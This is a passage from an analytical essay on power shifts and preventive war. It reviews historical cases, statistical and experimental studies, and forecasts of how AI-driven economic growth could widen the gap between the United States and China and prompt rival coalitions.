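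Some prominent people drew the conclusion that the model suggests and made the case for a preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among them. In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote a private note about building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. The historian Gentile says that the idea of preventive war was widespread in American post-war planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. Historians have documented serious discussion of an attack at high levels of Truman's administration, but he never ordered one.

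One explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union is that it would have struggled to win without unacceptable losses. It had sent most of its soldiers home, and the Soviet army could have retaliated in Western Europe. It had too few bombs and bombers for all the Soviet targets, and it didn't know enough about the Soviet nuclear programme to destroy it with a limited strike. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

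In the model, the declining state also doesn't attack if its losses from war would be large enough. If c is 5 instead of 1, so that those losses equal half of the prize's total value, even the jump from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't lead to an attack, because attacking would be worth nothing and accepting could be worth 1.

But American military weakness was partly a choice. When the United States began to rearm in 1950, it greatly strengthened its conventional forces and nuclear arsenal within two years. It could have done so in 1946 if its leaders had wanted to be ready for a preventive war. Some scholars therefore put more weight on morality. An unprovoked attack would probably have killed millions of civilians, and officials doubted that the American public would support it.

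Bas and Coe add that American leaders thought they had more time than they did. Through the later 1940s, the main intelligence estimates gave 1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet nuclear test, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. A government that expects its monopoly to last several more years can put off war and the cost of preparing for it. The Soviet Union had good reason to hide its progress, because secrecy kept the United States from waiting until the last moment to strike. Spies and capable scientists helped the Soviets build a bomb years earlier than the Americans had forecast.

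This explanation is plausible, but Bas and Coe admit that they can't tell from their model whether the mistaken forecast was needed to prevent an attack or the costs alone would have been enough. Events after 1949 suggest that the costs mattered more. The Soviet Union had few bombs at first, and the United States kept a large nuclear lead for years. If American leaders had only been waiting for the right moment, the surprise in 1949 should have made them more willing to attack before the Soviet arsenal grew, but they rearmed instead.

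An attempt to limit atomic weapons by agreement had failed by then. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Soviet leaders refused, and no third country could have guaranteed the deal for either side.

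Soviet policy then changed roughly as a declining rival would fear. Bas and Coe note that Stalin avoided provoking war with the United States during its nuclear monopoly, although he tightened his control over Eastern Europe. After the Soviet test he became bolder, and in 1950 he approved and supplied North Korea's invasion of South Korea. The new weapon may not have been the main reason, but the war was an early sign of how the end of the monopoly could hurt the United States.

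A temporary monopoly on muskets may have led Maori tribes in northern New Zealand to launch the kind of attack that Truman avoided. European ships brought them muskets early in the nineteenth century, and they then raided tribes further south that had none. By some estimates the wars cut the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because they expected traders to arm the others very soon. Revenge and the chance of easy conquest could also explain the raids. Still, both conditions that held back the United States were missing, since tribes with muskets stood to lose little by fighting and could not expect their advantage to last.

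President Dwight Eisenhower was still contemplating preventive war in 1953, after the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the government might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a different motive for attack, which doesn't require any shift in power. A state may decide that one war would cost less than deterring its rival forever. The United States kept paying for deterrence until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

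## Does a faster power shift make war more likely?

The bargaining model implies that a fast shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one, because power moves further before the two sides can renegotiate. People often confuse this claim with the claims that war is more likely when two states are about equally strong or when one overtakes the other. Evidence about parity or overtaking is only indirect evidence about speed, because two countries can stay equal for decades without either overtaking the other, and a leader can pull away quickly without overtaking anyone.

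### Parity and overtaking

Overtaking has been a better warning sign of war than parity. In Houweling and Siccama's count of major powers, 46% of the pairs in which one country overtook the other fought, twice the rate of other pairs. But they counted overtaking after a sudden spurt the same as overtaking after a slow convergence, so their result doesn't show whether a faster shift makes war more likely.

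Data sets covering all states show more disputes between states of similar power. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, argues that this is mostly a side effect of when and where states came into being. New states tend to appear in clusters, for example when an empire breaks up. Neighbours of the same age develop at a similar pace, so they are about equally strong, and they may have unsettled borders to fight over. Gibler tested several measures of the conditions in which states entered the international system, using data on militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. Accounting for any one of these measures removed the statistical relationship between parity and disputes. He also found no relationship between parity and war in the same period.

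This is a serious problem for the idea that equality is dangerous in itself. It is less of a problem for the claim about great-power overtakings, because great powers are a small part of Gibler's data. He also finds that states' capabilities are largely static. If so, most pairs of states provide little evidence about the effect of a faster power shift, however many years the data cover. The results will depend on the few pairs whose relative power changed a lot.

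### Allison's 12 wars in 16 cases

Graham Allison's count of power transitions is much better known than these studies. In his 2017 book on the Thucydides Trap, he listed 16 cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s.

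Allison's war rate of 75% is far above Houweling and Siccama's 46%, probably mainly because they selected cases differently. Houweling and Siccama found 14 pairs of major powers in which one overtook the other and the two did not fight in the same period, while Allison has only two peaceful cases from those years. The counts aren't fully comparable, because Houweling and Siccama included every pair of major powers and Allison looked only for challenges to a ruling power. Still, his rate depends on how many peaceful transitions he recognized, and these are easy to miss. If he overlooked eight, the true rate would be 50%.

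Some of Allison's coding is also doubtful. He treats the First World War as a result of Germany's rise against Britain, but German strategists also considered attacking Russia because they feared its growth, as Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) point out in *Preventive Wars*. Germany was rising against one rival and expected to decline against another, so the war could count as evidence for two different theories. He also counts Japan as the rising power in its war with the United States, although Japan's economy was a small fraction of America's. On Levy's reading, that war would be a case of a leader pulling away.

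Even if all 16 of Allison's cases were correct and independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of war would run from about 50% to 90%. Allison says that war between the United States and China is not inevitable. His count doesn't separate fast rises from slow ones, so it can't show whether speed matters.

### Risk per year and risk per transition

Faster growth could make war less likely by shortening the time that two states spend near parity. Alsharabati concluded in 1997 that slow transitions are more dangerous because they leave more time for some incident to start a war. In a 2009 MIT student thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Fogg instead found that war was more likely when power shifted faster. He used more than 571,000 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year between 1821 and 2001. He measured speed as the average yearly change,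 over five years, in the gap between the two states' scores on the Composite Index of National Capability.

These conclusions may be compatible, because Fogg estimated the risk in a single year, whereas Alsharabati's argument is about how many risky years a transition contains. At Germany's pace before 1914, two economies would stay close in size for about seven times as long as at China's pace since 1980. The faster transition would therefore be more dangerous overall only if its yearly risk were more than about seven times as high. An economy growing 30% a year against a rival's 2% would go from 80% to 125% of the rival's size in less than two years. For that transition to be more dangerous than one at Germany's pace, its yearly risk would have to be over thirty times as high.

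Fogg's result is also weaker than the number of observations suggests. He counted any use of force between two states as a war, so a border skirmish has the same weight as an invasion. Two of the index's six components, troops and military spending, rise quickly when governments expect a war, so in some cases the approach of war may have caused the fast shift. Using gross domestic product instead would avoid some of this problem, but Fogg rejected it because a rich country with a small army has little military influence.

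He also found that the dissatisfied state did not usually provoke the wars that broke out during transitions. That fits the bargaining model better than it fits Organski's argument.

### Actual growth and expected growth

Kim and Morrow's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) found that the rising state's growth rate had no effect on the probability of war. Their formal model helps explain why this could be so even if fast growth alarms a declining state.

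Two states in the model dispute a territory during a transition that runs from t = −1 to t = 1, with parity at t = 0. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, works through the mathematics. If neither state has any special liking or dislike for risk, a war that starts at time t gives the rising state an average share of 1/2 + rt/6, where r measures how fast relative power is changing. The rising state can challenge its rival at any time. A rival that gives in once will have to keep giving in, and its share will shrink as its chances in a war get worse. If it fights, the outcome of the war settles the border for the rest of the period. The declining state therefore fights to lock in today's odds, and this is worth the cost of war, C, when:

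r(1 − t)² / 12 > C

War breaks out only if the rising state makes a challenge and the declining state refuses it. A faster power shift makes the declining state willing to fight until later in the transition. But it also gives the rising state more reason to wait, because its rival will eventually concede without a war and will then have to concede more.

To see the two effects together, suppose the transition takes 20 years, the rising state starts with 30% of the territory, and a war harms each side as much as losing the entire territory for ten weeks.

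| Shift in power | Rising state's average share from a war, first year to last | Declining state would fight until | Both would fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (r = 0.3) | 45% to 55% | Year 11 | Years 0 to 8 |
| Fast (r = 0.9) | 35% to 65% | Year 15 | Years 4 to 12 |

War is possible for about eight years in both cases, and the faster shift only makes that period start later. The result depends on how much territory the rising state already holds. If it holds 10%, the faster shift lengthens the dangerous period from about 10 years to 14. If it holds 35%, the slow shift still leads to war but the fast one doesn't, because the rising state would rather wait. In this model, faster growth can raise or lower the risk of war, so a study that averages over many cases might find no effect.

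Kim and Morrow also give parity no special importance. They argue that a predictable shift should affect a rising state's demands in the same way whether it takes that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's capabilities.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson studied the declining state's decision whether to attack. They argued that earlier tests had used observed power, although the theory is about the power leaders expect. They used a statistical model that forecasts power to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war. When that expected chance rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it.

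Both findings can be true. Bell and Johnson counted only attacks on the state with improving prospects, which left out that state's own decision to wait or fight. Kim and Morrow examined whether war occurs at all, so a rising state's patience can offset its rival's alarm. Bell and Johnson also measured expected shifts in power, while Kim and Morrow measured actual growth. Governments can overestimate or underestimate future growth, and if a preventive attack succeeds, the growth it was meant to stop won't appear in the data.

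Bell and Johnson's measure only approximates what leaders believed, since a forecast made with modern data may differ from one a foreign ministry made in 1910. Their finding is also about how far power is expected to shift, which is not quite the same as how fast. But it applies to any state whose prospects are improving, including one already ahead, so it is the most relevant of these statistical results for a leader pulling away, although in the bargaining model the danger fades once the lead is large.

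Weak but rising states sometimes go to war, although the standard bargaining models predict that they will keep the peace while they grow. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) gives Germany and Japan in the Second World War as examples. Japan had been growing for decades, but by 1941 it was falling behind the United States, so whether a researcher would call it rising or declining depends on whether they measure its past growth or its prospects against America.

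A shift in power may cause a war only after a delay, according to Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015), a study of slow but persistent shifts. A test that compares growth and wars in the same year, or that looks back only five years, could therefore miss the connection.

Dong Sun Lee studied great-power shifts between 1860 and 1945 and concluded that military strategy decides whether a shift leads to war. A declining state that sees a way to win quickly has a better reason to attack than one that expects years of fighting. This could explain why equally fast shifts have had different results. It also fits the American decision not to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s.

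### A laboratory test

Historical data can't show what would have happened if a particular rival had grown more slowly. In a laboratory, researchers can change the size of a power shift and see how people respond. Abbink and colleagues recruited 470 students at Nanjing Audit University to play 20 rounds of a bargaining game for small sums of money.

Each round had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player offered the declining player a share, and the declining player either accepted or fought. A fight at either stage cancelled every offer, cost each player 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20. In the main version, the declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30% in the second. Fighting in the first stage was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. Accepting was worth at most 10, because a declining player who received all 10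 tokens in the first stage would gain nothing by fighting in the second and so could not demand more.

In the version with a smaller shift, the declining player started with a 70% chance of winning instead of 80%. That made fighting worth 9 tokens, which the rising player could match. Five more versions kept the larger shift and changed something else.

| Version | Prediction | Fought in the first stage |
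|---|---|---|
| Larger shift | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | Peace | 41.0% |
| Larger shift, binding promise about the second stage | Peace | 44.3% |
| Larger shift, free conversation before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Larger shift, same partner in every round | War | 37.4% |
| Larger shift, fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Larger shift, fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

War was about 16 percentage points more common with the larger shift, whereas the theory predicted war every time with the larger shift and never with the smaller one. Part of the reason is that nearly half of the rising players in the smaller shift offered less than the 9 tokens needed to make peace worthwhile. When rising players offered all 10 tokens, declining players fought 25% of the time with the smaller shift and 47% of the time with the larger one.

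Abbink and colleagues made the shift smaller by making the declining player weaker at the start, which also lowered the value of fighting immediately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shift's size. The game varied how far power moved between one negotiation and the next, not how long a shift took. In the bargaining model, speed matters only because a faster shift moves power further between negotiations.

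Letting the players converse freely reduced fighting by 28 points, more than making the shift smaller did, even though nothing they wrote was binding. Merely announcing the rising player's planned offer for the second stage made no difference. With free conversation, many pairs seem to have agreed to split the tokens evenly, 5 each, in both stages. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 only 31% of the time, compared with 66% without conversation. Because governments talk to each other all the time, the version without conversation probably exaggerates how often a shift of this size would lead to war.

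The cost of fighting also had a large effect. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, the rate of fighting fell to 8%. Cost has little effect in Fearon's formula, but here the rising player couldn't take back the first 10 tokens, so a declining player who accepted them avoided the cost for good. Countries can rarely be so sure of keeping what they have gained.

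Abbink and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by Tingley in which preventive wars were more common when future payoffs counted for more, which supports the model's prediction that patient governments are more likely to attack. But they acknowledge that students who stand to lose a few yuan are a poor guide to leaders who might lose millions of citizens.

### Few wars and no comparable growth gap

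The evidence on great powers comes from very few wars, and even these may not show the effect of power shifts clearly, because a large war usually needs another cause besides a power shift. Kim and Morrow argue that nobody starts a war expecting it to be long and bloody. In their view, shifts in power cause small wars, which become large ones when other powers have their own reasons to join. The First World War, for example, began with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. A fast shift could therefore lead to a brief war, a world war or no war, depending on alliances and disputes that have little to do with growth.

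Including smaller states gives researchers more wars to study, but it makes them rely on a crude index of power. Carroll and Kenkel found that the ratio of two states' scores barely helps to predict who wins a dispute. Measurements of how fast power shifts are even less reliable, because they combine the errors from two different years. The typing error about Russia's army would have looked like a doubling of Russian power, then a collapse once the figures returned to normal. Random errors tend to hide real effects, so Kim and Morrow's failure to find an effect of growth is weaker evidence against one than it would be with a good measure.

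Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war so much that the older cases are less relevant to the strongest states today. In the experiment, raising the cost of fighting did much more to prevent war than making the shift smaller. But a technology that threatened a rival's nuclear forces would lower the cost of war for the side that had it, and the rival might then be even more afraid to wait.

The growth gaps in these data are far smaller than those in some forecasts for AI. Over five years, the period Fogg used, German output rose by about 4% relative to British output at the average pace of 1870 to 1913. Chinese output rose by about 29% relative to American output at its average pace since 1980. In the same time, a leader growing at 30% a year would more than triple its output relative to a rival growing at 2%. No statistical relationship estimated from past growth rates can be reliable that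 far outside the data.

The end of the Cold War is probably the closest historical case of a leader pulling away at such speed. The Soviet Union lost about half its population when it broke up in 1991, and Russia's economy then shrank for most of the decade. Relative power moved towards the United States much faster than it had moved towards Germany or China, and neither Soviet nor Russian leaders attacked. But nuclear weapons protected them, and a failing economy and political turmoil left them poorly placed to fight. A rival that had a healthy economy and was falling behind only because the leader was growing so fast would be more able to attack and perhaps have more reason to.

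## How far AI could widen the growth gap between states

No large economy is growing at close to 30% a year, and China is still growing faster than the United States. In its October 2026 forecasts, the IMF put American growth at 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, and Chinese growth at 4.5% and then 4.0%, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*. China, the challenger, is therefore gaining about two percentage points a year on the United States, the dominant state, in inflation-adjusted terms. American growth would have to make up that difference before the United States could start pulling away on this measure.

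### Growth and computing power in 2026

American and Chinese growth rates are closer in the latest quarterly figures than in the forecasts. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). The rate had been 2.5% in the first quarter and 2.2% in the second, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*. China's official figure for the third quarter was 4.5%, but that compares output with a year earlier. Financial Express' *China’s economy grew 4.5% in Q3* also gives the increase over the previous quarter, 1.2%, or about 4.9% at an annual rate. The United States therefore grew almost as fast as China that quarter, though a single quarter doesn't establish a trend and the Commerce Department had revised the American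 figure up from 3.4%.

Economists disagree about how much of American growth comes from AI, mainly because of imports. GDP counts only what a country produces. If an American company buys servers made in Taiwan, the purchase adds to investment, but statisticians subtract the import. Computing equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, and American companies make much of it in Asia. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in technology and software. Economists at Goldman Sachs later concluded that AI investment had made "basically zero" difference to growth that year. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed to AI 0.3 points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters.

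Estimates for 2026 vary less. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, estimates AI's contribution by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports. By this method, AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter, after a drag of 0.45 points from imported computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That was about 35% of growth, or 29% of the revised figure of 2.5%. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, also puts the share at about a third. It would have been half with a broader definition of technology and without subtracting imports.

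AI investment is therefore probably adding somewhat less than one percentage point a year to American growth. This boost comes from building data centres and lasts only while spending keeps rising. If companies spent the same sum every year, it would fall to zero. A lasting growth gap would have to come from what the AI does once it is running. The IMF, quoted in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*, says faster productivity growth "remains to be seen".

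There is no similar estimate for China. A Chinese statistics official credited "new growth drivers" with more than 40% of the country's growth in the first three quarters of 2026, according to *China's new growth drivers gain ground* in the state newspaper Global Times. These drivers include high-end manufacturing and modern services, so the figure is a poor measure of AI's effect. But China is clearly taking part in the AI boom. It and the United States together accounted for over 75% of net AI-related imports in 2025.

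The IMF also looked at what would happen if countries adopted AI faster and invested more in it. World output would be 0.6% higher by 2029, with most of the benefit going to the United States and China. Both would grow relative to other countries, but the gap between the two would not necessarily widen. If the productivity gains failed to appear, investment and share prices would fall and American output would be 1.8% lower by 2028, which could reduce the American lead.

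The United States has a much bigger advantage in computing power than in growth. It had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The underlying data cover only 10% to 20% of the capacity of the world's large computing clusters, so the true share could be quite different. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, but this leaves out Chinese public spending, which one estimate put at $56 billion for 2025. More computing power lets a country run more AI, but the benefit to its economy depends on what that AI can do and on whether other countries can rent or copy it.

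### The White House on a second Great Divergence

In a January 2026 paper, the White House Council of Economic Advisers considered whether AI could repeat the Great Divergence of the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialized grew much faster than the rest. The council collected estimates of how much AI will raise GDP. Most of them give the total increase over a number of years, so they look larger than yearly growth rates would. The last column of this table converts four of the ten-year estimates to yearly rates.

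| Estimate | Region | Increase in GDP after ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.9% to 1.6% | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Goldman Sachs | World | 7% | 0.7 points |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | World | 1% to 15% | 0.1 to 1.4 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | United States | 20% to 45% | 1.8 to 3.8 points |

The Council of Economic Advisers summarizes the range of estimates as 1% to more than 45%. The top figure comes from a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which AI can do every task that people do and the economy grows by 45% a year, reaching about 41 times its original size after ten years. All the other estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The Council largely leaves *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work) out of its analysis, although it says that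 AI able to do all human tasks would cause explosive growth.

None of these figures is a forecast of the growth gap between the United States and China. A 7% increase in world output wouldn't change any country's relative power if every country gained equally. The closest estimate in the paper is from a study by Alonso and colleagues, who put the long-run gain for the United States at between 4.7% and 19.5%. The high figure applies if AI mostly replaces unskilled workers, which is also the case in which countries diverge. Otherwise, the Council compares countries' AI investment, models and usage, and finds the United States first on most measures, followed by China and then the European Union.

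The paper is also a political document. It quotes President Donald Trump's promise that America will win the AI race and ends with a favourable account of his policies. Some of its arguments are weak in ways that suit this purpose. It suggests that the lowest estimates are already out of date because AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in early 2025. But that figure measures spending on construction and equipment, before any gain in productivity, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The paper also notes that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 since late 2022, but the partnership didn't exist for most of that period. The Council's table usefully collects other people's estimates, but the paper gives little reason to expect the United States to pull away from China in particular.

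### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he describes as speculative, takes up the case that the Council leaves out. He asks whether growth alone could give a country a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all other states, even if it never attacked anyone or broke any international rules.

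Today, a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could do both. It could use extra output to add labour, which would produce more output. Davidson thinks growth could then become *superexponential*, meaning the yearly growth rate rises over time. Under exponential growth, an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Under superexponential growth, the larger economy is further along the same growth curve, so it grows faster and its lead widens.

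He illustrates this with an equation for an economy's size after t years:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the starting size and k is a constant that sets the pace. Differentiating the equation gives dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy. An economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table shows two economies that start at sizes 2 and 1, with k = 0.01.

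| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

For the first 25 years, the growth gap stays below three percentage points, less than China's average gap over the United States since 1980. Most of the divergence comes in the last decade, so the smaller country's government might see nothing unusual in the growth figures for a generation. The pace depends entirely on k, and doubling k would halve all the times.

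The equation can't hold forever, because it makes the larger economy infinite in year 50. Davidson expects growth to stop eventually at the limits of technology. He thinks a country's output would have to double every couple of years for it to make up the vast majority of the world economy before then. He finds it plausible that labour and infrastructure could one day double in weeks, but nobody has evidence of that yet.

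The equation also treats each country as cut off from the others. Countries that trade contribute to each other's growth, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with one another but not with the United States, and got the same technology at the same time, the bloc would start at size 3 and the United States at size 1. With k = 0.01, the American share of world output would fall from 25% to under 5% in 30 years. To outgrow everyone else without trading with them, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output.

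Davidson thinks the United States could pass that mark because of its lead in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (This only works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's grows eightfold, from about a third to about 2.7, since eight times the current American share of a quarter would be more than the whole world's output.) But Britain started from a very small share and produced only about a tenth of the world's output even at its peak, so its rise is weak evidence that a country already producing a quarter could reach 70%. It is easier to imagine a bloc passing the mark, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

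Even a country with most of the world's output would need some imports. American companies, for example, can't make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson argues that the leader may be able to withstand the loss of trade. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. This assumes that everyone loses the same share of output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while everyone else lost only half, the two sides would end up the same size. The leader could limit the damage by cutting its ties gradually, or use the threat of cutting them to get a trade deal that preserved its lead. If output was doubling every year or faster, it would recover from even a large loss fairly soon.

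Davidson considers technological diffusion the most serious objection, since it could let rivals keep up. The leader's own AI companies would speed diffusion by competing to sell their services abroad. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI would probably earn the most by working with them. In one of his examples, American AI systems tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, which Germany then owns. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales and accept slower growth at home.

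A delay in copying also matters more when growth is faster. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path one year later. If the leader grows at 30% a year, it stays 30% larger than the rival. If its output doubles every year, it stays twice as large, and if its output doubles every month, more than 4,000 times as large. Diffusion could therefore keep rivals close to the leader at the growth rates of the next few years but not later, unless copying sped up as much as growth did.

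Finally, outgrowing the world might set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal economies formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop countries that shared an ideology such as democracy, or a single country whose government could prevent a split. His point about ideology seems too optimistic for an American-led bloc. The United States produces nearly half of its alliance's combined output. Its allies would have to trust it not to leave them behind later, which is the same commitment problem that makes rivals distrust a rising state.

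Davidson tentatively concludes that one country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it had more than half of world output and made a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also happen if a small group seized power in the leading country and used obedient AI to run the government and economy. The leader might then make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Davidson is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

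He deliberately leaves out military responses, which is a large omission when the question is about power transitions. A policy of shutting other countries out would be hard to hide, and those countries would see that their position was about to get much worse. The bargaining model suggests that this is when a declining state is most tempted to attack.

### Why growth could be much slower

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth very much. One reason is that the tasks still done by humans would hold back the rest. Soto and colleagues point out that a 10% improvement at one task doesn't make a whole firm 10% more productive if the bottleneck is another task. A programmer who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for someone to test and approve it.

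A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose AI does half of all the work in an economy instantly and for free, people move to the other half, and that half takes as much human time as before. Output can then double at most. A doubling over 20 years would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. If AI did 90% of the work, output could rise tenfold, which would add about 12 points a year over the same period. This limit on output disappears only when AI can do all the work, as in Hanson's model.

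Firms have to fit AI into their own systems, which is expensive and slow. Surveys show that usage is shallow even where many firms have adopted AI. Hardware has also become a constraint, especially memory chips, and two Korean companies supply about 70% of the world's main type. Past technologies took a long time to raise productivity. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, much of the American productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s.

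The data so far are consistent with these doubts. Soto and colleagues compared labour productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as information and finance, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were already transforming the economy, the most exposed industries should be pulling ahead faster than before. Soto and colleagues don't rule out that this will happen later, because adoption is still shallow and the gains from earlier technologies lagged investment by years.

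These are good reasons to expect slow growth from AI that helps people do their jobs. They are less convincing for AI and robots that could replace people in every job, including installing AI and building chip factories. The disagreement is largely about whether such systems will exist, how soon, and how cheaply they could do physical work. Neither Davidson nor the economists who study the past few years have much evidence on any of this.

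### Three growth gaps

Given this uncertainty, the table covers several growth gaps. In each case, the leader's rivals grow at 3% a year. The last column shows how long a leader that starts with a quarter of world output would take to reach half, the level that Davidson's argument requires.

| Leader's growth | Growth gap | Relative doubling time | Leader's relative size after ten years | From a quarter to half of world output |
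|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1 point | 72 years | 1.1 times | 114 years |
| 13% a year | 10 points | 7.5 years | 2.5 times | 12 years |
| 30% a year | 27 points | 3 years | 10 times | 5 years |

A growth gap of 1 percentage point is ordinary. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in 2026 and the euro zone's by 1.1%. The middle estimates in the Council's table would also produce a gap of roughly 1 point if one country got all of the benefit from AI and its rivals got none. But for the United States to outgrow China by 1 point instead of trailing it by 2.2, American growth would have to rise by more than 3 points relative to Chinese growth.

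A gap of 10 percentage points would be wider than the average of roughly 6.5 points between Chinese and American growth since 1990. It would also far exceed every estimate the Council collected for AI short of full automation. For a gap that wide, AI would probably have to do most of the work in the leading economy, and rivals would have to be slow to copy it.

The last case, 30% growth against 3%, is hypothetical. No large economy has sustained such growth, and current figures give no sign that one is about to. Growth of 30% is still slower than the 45% in Hanson's model, and much slower than the doubling of physical capital in about a year that Davidson guesses would follow AGI. Most forecasts of growth this fast assume nearly full automation. Even if it is unlikely, the case is worth considering because it would leave other governments only a few years to respond.

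Any of these gaps could also favour China. Its economy is about 64% as large as America's at market exchange rates, so China would first be a challenger catching up, and would pull away as the leader only after reaching parity. Reaching parity would take about 46 years if China grew 1 percentage point a year faster than the United States, five years if it grew 10 points faster, and less than two years if it grew at 30% and the United States at 3%.

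## How long rival coalitions take to form

Even if a leader that starts with a quarter of world output grows 30% a year while all other countries grow 3%, it would need almost five years to match their combined output. But the others can only use their greater combined size if they act together, and they may do so slowly or not at all when the leader's strength is mainly economic.

### Reasons to ally and reasons to hold back

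Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, argued that states ally against whichever state becomes too strong, because no higher authority will protect them from it. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) quotes his summary that in international politics "success leads to failure". Stephen Walt amended the theory, arguing that states ally against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest. In his version, a state is more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack, or seems to have aggressive aims. This helps explain why Western Europe sided with the United States after 1945, although the Soviet Union was weaker.

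If Waltz is right, other states will eventually combine against a fast-growing leader however it behaves, whereas Walt's theory implies that a distant leader with a reputation for restraint could grow a great deal before they did.

States often fail to ally even when they agree about the danger. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects several reasons, including buck-passing. Suppose ten countries would each gain 20 from holding back a leader, and each gives up 5 to contribute, which raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. If all ten contribute, each ends up 15 better off. But a single contribution is worth only 2 to the country that makes it, less than the 5 it gives up, so each country would rather leave the job to the other nine. Distant countries are especially likely to do this, because they expect the leader's neighbours to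 resist first. If the leader's power comes from trade and technology, there may be no obvious front-line states, and every country can wait for another to act.

Governments also hesitate because the leader might punish whoever signs first. States have rarely started a war to block an alliance. The Truman administration did not use force to prevent the Sino-Soviet treaty of 1950, and Russia did not attack when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. But Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, four months after NATO had promised it eventual membership. An economic leader can also punish a country without going to war, by closing its market to that country or, if it leads in AI, by cutting off access to its models and chips.

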